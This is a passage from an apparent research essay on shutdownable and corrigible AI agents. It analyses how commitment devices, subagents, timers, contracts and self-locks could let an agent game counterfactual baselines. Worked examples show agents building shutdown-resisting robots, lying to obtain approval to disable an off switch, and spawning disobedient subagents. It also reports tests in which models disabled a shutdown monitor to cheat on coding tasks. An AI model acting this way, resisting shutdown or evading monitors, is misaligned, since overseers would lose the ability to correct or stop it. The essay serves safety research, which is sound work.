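| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

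Every model moved in the direction the theory predicts, but all four still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test, where Neutrality requires them never to pay. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* points out that two models fell below 50% on the small gains, which can't be explained by training simply making the models choose more randomly. The models also still influenced their shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work at a given shutdown time. None of these tests let a model make its shutdown depend on later news, so they don't show how it would use a commitment device.

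### The arm returns

A neutral agent values an option by what it expects given each length of time it might run before shutdown. Because the agent conditions on that length, the arm that defeated the 2015 compensation term works here too. Suppose an agent earns its user $2 over two days. On the third day it will earn $3 if a coin has landed heads and nothing if it has landed tails. There is a 10% chance of a shutdown before the third day, whichever way the coin has landed. The agent expects $2 given an early shutdown and $3.50 given a late one.

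If the agent builds an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails, a late shutdown means the coin landed heads, and the second figure rises to $5. The arm earns the user nothing, because the third day was worthless on tails anyway, so the true average stays at $3.35. But an agent that gives both lengths equal weight would pay up to 75 cents to build it.

Thornley acknowledges this problem and gives an example in which the agent resists shutdown. A coin again decides whether the third day is worth $3 or nothing. If it is worth nothing, the agent will certainly be running that day, but if it is worth $3, there is an 80% chance that people will shut the agent down before then. The agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the day is worth $3, which lowers the chance of early shutdown in that case to 20%. The robot raises the agent's expected total given a late shutdown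 from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its total given an early one at $2, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

The agent has to build the robot before it sees the coin. Once it knows that the third day is worth $3, resisting would cost it something at both lengths and gain it nothing. Thornley therefore argues that designers can discourage the trick by making commitments expensive. A robot that costs $1 isn't worth building in this example. But the agent would still pay up to about 42 cents, and a program may be able to schedule a script for far less.

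Thornley also expects the agent to use the cheapest device, even one that people are bound to notice. If it can buy a hidden robot for $1 or a visible one for 50 cents, it chooses the visible one, although this raises the chance of an immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. This helps only if hiding the device takes extra resources, and a few lines in a large program may go unnoticed without any effort. If the cheapest device is hidden, Thornley thinks the agent would probably arrange to shut itself down at once unless it received the very best news. Such an agent would be fairly safe, but it would rarely finish its work.

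Rewriting its own preferences would serve the agent as well as using a robot would. Thornley notes that, before a coin toss, a neutral agent may favour a plan that it will refuse to carry out afterwards, which gives it a reason to change itself in advance. The reply is again that such changes are difficult, take resources and are likely to be visible.

Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested a case that needs no commitment device. Suppose the agent in the paperclip table treats surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, compared with 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that surviving with hardly any effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, that small effort raises its chance of survival from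 10% to 10.01%.

### Threats, loans and machines that stay on

A neutral agent has no reason to threaten people who might press the shutdown button. The only benefit of committing to wreck something after an early shutdown is that a late shutdown becomes more likely, and the agent doesn't value that. It would also refuse the bet that loses a million paperclips after a press, because it counts its losses no matter when it is shut down.

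Training fixes the agent's betting odds, so they can still be wrong. Suppose a lender pays the user 70 cents now, in return for $1 on Friday if the agent is still running. The agent gains 70 cents if it is shut down early and loses 30 if it is shut down late, so with equal weights it accepts. If it is really 80% likely to be running on Friday, the loan loses 10 cents on average. The lender also now has a dollar at stake, and so a reason to oppose a shutdown. Thornley's argument that neutral agents allow shutdown assumes that resisting nearly always has some downside for them, but here the agent gains a defender and expects to profit. Thornley doesn't discuss loans, but does accept that an agent might block its shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. The precaution suggested for that case is to have several independent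 ways to shut the agent down, which would also help against the lender.

A subagent that outlives its maker is harder to rule out. Suppose a subagent that ignores orders to stop will make 10 paperclips after its maker is shut down, and one that obeys them will make 6 on average. If both take the same resources to build, the disobedient one is better no matter when its maker is shut down, so Neutrality, which makes the agent neutral only about its own shutdown, requires the agent to build that one.

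*Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes in its discussion that POST by itself guarantees nothing about subagents. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to make a capable subagent is to copy itself, and that the copy would be neutral too. To build a capable subagent that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face an alignment problem of its own. This is plausible for subagents as capable as their maker, but a simple machine with fixed instructions and no off switch needs no such training.

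### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives:

1. Deference: the agent gains a point for proposing an action and waiting for a person's approval. It loses a point for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses up to a point for changing the chance that its off switch works.
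3. Truthfulness: it gains a point if everything it says is true and loses one otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses up to a point for side effects.
5. The task: it gains or loses up to B points.

The agent maximizes the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights fall from first to last, and they also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty that matters. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 will do. Acting without approval then costs 68 points. The most it could gain is 67, made up of 44 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 2 for the task. Switch access can't tip the balance, because waiting leaves the switch alone.

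Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the agent and a person may each know things the other doesn't. Every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes the impact penalty, and then does the task as well as those constraints allow. The person doesn't have to be fully rational. If Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution also hold, people end up no worse off on average. Commitments can't benefit the agent in this setting because there is no later round.

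A later theorem covers many rounds, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per round, and allows for errors in learning and planning. It assumes that all three safety margins built into the weights exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact is always smaller than α₄, and the rules for the weights make S larger than 4.5α₄, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/9 and γ below 0.1. The theorem therefore applies only to an agent that values a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point now.

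Even then, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. The bound on the chance of failure multiplies the learning and planning errors by a term that is more than a billion for ten rounds.

A more patient agent's top objective would give it a reason to resist shutdown. It gains 34 points each time it waits for approval, and it can't wait for approval once it is off. Suppose people will shut it down after this round unless it disables the switch, and it could otherwise run for ten more rounds. If γ is 0.9, those rounds are worth about 199 points for deference alone. The agent could get a person to approve disabling the switch by lying about what the action does. It would lose 44 points for the lie, 23 for the broken switch and at most 21 for the side effects. That is at most 88 points in total, so it would still come out ahead. If γ is 0.1, the later rounds are worth less than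 4 points and the agent stays honest. Designers could remove the incentive to resist by also awarding the deference points in every round after a shutdown. This would again be compensation, but a fixed amount that doesn't depend on a counterfactual.

### Inherited values and a moving baseline

The theorem for many rounds also covers agents that create other agents with a "spawn" command. Nayebi defines this command so that every new agent inherits the five objectives. The rule that subagents must obey shutdown orders therefore holds by assumption. The theorem doesn't show that the agent would choose to build obedient subagents, and it doesn't cover machines the agent builds in some other way.

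People must approve each action, which would stop many dangerous machines as long as people understand what they are approving. But Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a machine with a long enough timer could pass the check.

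The low-impact objective extends attainable utility, and whether an agent can exploit it by restricting its own future actions depends on the auxiliary rewards. Nayebi's formula compares expected features of the world, and the suggested features don't depend on what the agent could do. One is the chance that somebody could switch the agent off in the next step while it does nothing, and another is whether its objectives and weights are unchanged. An agent gains nothing on either by disabling its own ability to turn. Adding rewards based on the agent's own abilities would bring this loophole back.

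Timers are a more serious weakness. Nayebi's first version compared the state after each action with the current state. The version published in February 2026 uses a stepwise inaction baseline and looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent gets approval for a machine that will cover the off switch two steps later. As with the vase on the conveyor belt, the first comparison ends before the damage happens, and the next baseline already includes it, so neither the low-impact nor the switch-access objective penalizes the agent. The first version would have penalized the agent when the machine covered the switch, but it would also have penalized the agent if someone else had broken the switch.

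Nayebi argues that the baseline is safe from manipulation because it depends on the environment, not on the agent's policy. But a machine the agent has already built is part of the environment, and Nayebi's model explicitly includes active subagents in the state of the world.

This agent gains less from contracts than a neutral agent does. Money counts only towards the task, so in a single round no payment can outweigh the points it gets for deference. Over many rounds, a patient agent might want a contract that gives someone else a reason to keep it running, because it would keep earning those points.

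### An AI that wants to be switched off

Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a third way to avoid compensation by making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. The AI runs in a deliberately weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between them. An AI with dangerous abilities could escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off, while a less capable one can't reach the switch, so it does the work.

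This removes the usual reason for self-preservation, but the AI might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. These subagents would keep running after it shut down, and nothing in its goal requires them to be stoppable. Conitzer would therefore ask for a quick shutdown with little effect on the world, and make the switch so easy to use that preparations aren't worthwhile. He concedes that such instructions are hard to specify precisely.

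Whether an AI helps other AIs shut down also depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, it has no reason to help them, because doing so doesn't cause its own shutdown. Under functional decision theory, it might stay on for a while to help similar AIs shut down, since it would expect them to do the same for it. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down without help from other AIs, which might be enough to prevent this delay.

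## What allows a commitment to move the baseline

A commitment device can raise an agent's score without improving the world only if the agent's policy affects the comparison in its objective. This can happen in four ways: the agent acts before the branch point, ties the counterfactual event to good news, changes its own future options, or behaves in a way that other people predict. If a designer prevents all four, a commitment cannot change the comparison, but most known fixes have drawbacks.

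### A general model

Suppose an agent with policy p maximizes

E[u(w) − k d(w, c)],

where w is the actual outcome, c is the counterfactual one, u is the value of what happens, d compares the two outcomes, and k is the weight of the comparison. In an impact penalty, d is the deviation measure, but d doesn't have to be a distance. The contractor's fee fits the formula if u is the value of the finished site, k is 1 and d is what the site would have been worth without him. For a counterfactual oracle, u is 0 and d is the squared gap between its answer and what happens when nobody reads it. In utility indifference, d is usually negative after a press, so subtracting it pays the agent its compensation.

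To find c, we start from the state of the world at the branch point, suppose an event, and work out what follows:

c = F(b, e, q).

Here b is the state at the branch point, e is the sequence of chance events, and q is what other people expect the agent to do. The agent's policy can affect b, q, the weight we give to each possible e, or the formula for d.

### The four routes

An agent can change the baseline b when the counterfactual history branches off after the agent has had a chance to act. The contractor's demolition order, Holtman's sabotage device and any subagent under the stepwise baseline were all in place before that branch point. Another agent can also provide the device, as when one oracle commits to a machine that makes another oracle's hidden forecast come true.

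Conditioning lets the agent change which chance events count. Let N be the event that nobody presses the button. Then

E[u | N] = E[u] + Cov(u, N) / P(N),

where the covariance Cov(u, N) is positive if N tends to occur when u is high. In the example of the coin and the arm, E[u] is 5 and P(N) is 0.5. The arm can't change how the coin lands, but it raises the covariance from 0 to 2.5, so the baseline rises from 5 to 10. Intervening on the button removes the covariance, because N then no longer depends on the coin.

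Making an event unriggable fixes its probability but not its covariance with the reward, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the events in their causal counterfactual to be independent of the rewards attached to them. If the robot bartender could arrange to sell more drinks to exactly the adults a human had checked, it would gain from that correlation without changing how many people the human checks.

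If d depends on the best the agent could do from now on, the agent's own options affect d. The agent can then lower its measured power by locking in limits on its own future actions, or keep its measured power unchanged while a subagent acts for it.

If people can predict what the agent will do, it can change q even when the branch point comes before its first action. For example, an owner who reads a robot's program before switching it on may give it an easier task to avoid a threat. *Corrigibility Transformation* excludes this effect from its main performance guarantee by assuming that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes if they take the same actions. It argues that people would probably treat its agents better if the agents' goals were visible, because those agents accept correction. That is plausible, but an agent that makes threats can also benefit from having visible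 goals.

### Why closing all four is enough

Let ω stand for everything the agent can't influence, including how the world began and how every chance event turns out. If the branch point comes before anything the agent does, and nobody has predicted its policy, then b and q depend only on ω. If we intervene instead of conditioning, each ω keeps its original probability. The counterfactual outcome is then a function c(ω) that doesn't involve p. If d is also a fixed formula that ignores what the agent could do, the agent's expected score is

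Σ P(ω) × [u(w(p, ω)) − k d(w(p, ω), c(ω))],

where the sum runs over every possible ω. The policy now appears only in the actual outcome w. Two policies that lead to the same actual outcome in every case therefore get the same score, whatever they would have done in the counterfactual. A device that never goes off can help the agent only through its effects on the actual world, for example by frightening people.

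The argument requires c to be the same for each ω, not just on average. In the chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, swapping the two reward functions leaves each equally likely but reverses which one goes with which side of the coin. A fixed average still gives some protection. They proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse under every reward function it might learn.

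They also proved that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. But the equivalent process may be one nobody would have chosen. One example is the child whose parents each toss a coin to choose between banker and doctor. If both parents would say banker, the equivalent process makes the correct reward one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The expected rewards match, but the process penalizes becoming a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

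The argument also assumes that whoever calculates the score has an accurate model that the agent can't tamper with. It concerns only the comparison with the baseline, so the agent can still do harm in the actual world. If the owner compares only her own site with its baseline, the contractor can strip the neighbour's site without affecting his fee. The agent may also accept the penalty if the task is worth enough.

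### Why an agent would bind itself

An agent with a fixed objective usually has no reason to restrict its later choices, because it will still have the same objective when it makes them. An agent that would pay to restrict them anyway is called time-inconsistent. This is a weakness in its own right, since others could charge the agent for restrictions that don't help with its task.

Impact penalties can have this effect. Suppose a robot is walking 8 squares along a corridor to a blue button worth 2. A red button lies 3 squares south of the middle of the corridor, so it is 7 moves from either end. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 for reaching the red button, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot has an attainable utility penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline, so at each step it is penalized for any change in how soon it could reach the red button.

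Reaching the blue button along the corridor is worth 2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.86. The robot first approaches the red button and then moves away, so the penalties on the way add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 0.50, which leaves a score of 0.36.

Now suppose the robot can lock its steering for free, so that it can't turn south for 12 turns. The red button is then 15 turns away, and the robot incurs a single penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.27. Walking down the corridor adds no further penalty, because the lock now determines how soon the robot could reach the red button. Its score rises by 0.23 to 0.59, so it would give up as much as 0.23 to get the lock. In general, the lock raises the score by γ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴), which is positive for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Armstrong's original lock lasts more than 30 turns, which incurs a larger penalty but is still worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.9.

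The robot has a reason to bind itself under all three baselines, not just the stepwise one. With the starting state or the ordinary inaction baseline, which are the same in this grid because nothing else moves, the robot is penalized on every turn it spends fewer than 7 moves from the red button. The penalties for the corridor add up to 0.94, so the trip isn't worth making. But if the robot could fit a lock that always kept the red button exactly 7 turns away, it would incur no penalty and score 0.86.

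Unlike Schelling's house buyer, the robot binds itself only against choices it would never make.

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) traces the inconsistency to the deviation measure, which takes into account the best the agent could do, rather than to the baseline, which may be reset every turn. If the measure ignores the agent's available actions, the penalty is a reward that depends only on the current state and perhaps the previous one, and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself.

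But this distinction depends partly on how we describe the world. We could say that the robot is in a state where going south does nothing, rather than that it has lost the action "go south". The robot then counts as time-consistent because its set of actions hasn't changed, but it will still put itself in that state. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by turning the penalty into an ordinary reward.

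A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that an outside system could calculate the penalty as though the agent had never restricted itself. The system would have to ignore anything the agent told it about its restrictions. Otherwise, the agent could promise never to do anything that carried more than the minimum penalty. This would deal with the steering lock but not with a subagent, because an agent that stays at home while its subagent works hasn't restricted itself.

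An agent can have a motive to commit even without time inconsistency. Under the "twenty billion questions" penalty, an agent has no reason to lock its own steering, but with a stepwise baseline it still gains by building a subagent.

### The cases compared

The table shows which routes are open in each main design. "From the start" means the baseline branches off before the agent's first action.

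| Objective | Open routes | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, 2015 version | Conditioning, late branch point | Intervene on the button | The agent plans as if nobody will press it |
| Holtman's corrected compensation | Late branch point | Keep the stored reward function the same in both histories | The agent still needs another reason to keep subagents stoppable |
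| Policy counterfactual | Prediction | Hide the program from whoever sets the task | Nobody can inspect the agent first |
| Causal counterfactual | Conditioning | Use events independent of the reward | The agent acts as if a human had always checked |
| Several counterfactual oracles | Late branch point, prediction | Use one erasure for all of them | Every owner must share the same random draw |
| Attainable utility, from the start | Own options | Penalize only losses | Nothing limits the agent's power |
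| Relative reachability, from the start | Own options, but restricting them raises the penalty | None needed against self-restriction | None, but the agent can still gain power |
| "Twenty billion questions", from the start | Prediction | Don't switch on a similar AI if the first fails to start | People go without the AI's help |
| Any measure, stepwise baseline | Late branch point, and own options for some measures | Use long noop rollouts | The agent may pay for ordinary work, such as steering a car |
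| Neutral agents | Conditioning | Make commitments expensive | Designers have to keep even simple scripts expensive |
| Nayebi's five objectives | Late branch point | Compare outcomes further ahead | Predictions become longer and less reliable |

Several repairs leave the agent acting on incorrect probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved a result that helps explain why. If an agent receives a fixed reward when some unriggable event happens, and its normal reward otherwise, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain the event will never happen. Nothing it does can change its reward if the event occurs, so it will bet against the event at any odds.

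The compensation can also be fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent wouldn't expect to gain or lose anything by deleting its compensation term. They suggest making the compensation slightly too generous to give the agent a reason to keep it.

### Early and late branch points

An early branch point is hard to manipulate, but the baseline becomes harder to estimate as time passes. Suppose the site owner employs the contractor for ten years, and each year adds an independent error of about 1 to her estimate of what the site would have been worth without him. If she measures from the first day, her estimate will be off by about √10, or 3.2, after ten years. If she resets the baseline every January, it will be off by only about 1, but the contractor can place a new demolition order every December to lower the next baseline.

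An early baseline also leaves out what people have decided since. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make the process unriggable, designers must settle a great deal in advance. Even for a simple instruction like "ask a parent", they must define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

Impact penalties involve the same choice. Lindner and colleagues called for a new baseline because neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline handles offsetting well. Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it partly because an agent that does nothing receives no penalty. An agent with a subagent can exploit this property.

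Another option is to renew the baseline often but have the agent plan as if each renewal were the last. Holtman describes an agent whose reward function arrives through an input terminal. An ordinary agent might try to make the terminal send it a function that gives higher rewards. Holtman's agent plans as if its current function will stay in force forever, so tampering is worth nothing in its plans, while making paperclips now is worth 10. If people do send a new function, the agent uses it the next time it plans.

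*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a similar idea. The agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is what the action would be worth under its original goal if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 9, and stopping to disable the shutdown signal first is worth 8. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent earns the most, 9.1, by going straight to the target and accepting updates. It maximizes only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by preparing a better baseline for the next one.

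Both agents still plan as if no update will come. An agent with the transformed goal should therefore accept a bet in which it gains one paperclip if nobody updates it and loses a million if somebody does. An impact penalty would do the equivalent if the agent planned each action against a noop history that starts now, much as noop rollouts do, but this approach would have the same weakness once a subagent existed.

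### What counts as a subagent

Designers might try to avoid much of this by forbidding subagents. *Corrigibility Transformation* comes close to forbidding those that resist correction. It penalizes every action that creates an agent which doesn't accept updates, or which might create others that don't, by more than the agent could gain. This assumes the designers have a complete list of such actions. The paper leaves the general definition to later work and suggests that for now the list could contain actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates. That would cover a trained successor, but not a timer, a contract or a boulder rolling down a corridor.

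A broader rule could cover anything the agent makes that keeps working after the agent stops, but it would prevent a gardening robot from installing a sprinkler. Limiting the rule to things that pursue goals would allow the sprinkler, but it would also allow the boulder. The designers could instead forbid anything the agent sets going to change its score, but they would need to know why the agent did it. An agent could also learn by trial and error that a device raises its score, without ever planning to move a baseline.

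A subagent can be larger than its maker. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that builds a more powerful robot around itself. The outer robot promises to obey the inner one in situations that will never arise, and otherwise acts freely. In effect, the original agent has replaced itself with a version under weaker restrictions.

Current AI agents often delegate work. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and used an average of 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B started them in 12–13% of theirs. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, not to better results. A rule against these subagents would be easy to write because the agents start them through software that the designers control. It would be much harder to write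 a rule that also covered a scheduled script or a person the agent had persuaded to act for it.

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to check whether trained agents use commitments to move a baseline. The closest experiments measure whether agents accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* tested three language models on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs, compared with 1% when their instructions gave them the transformed goal.
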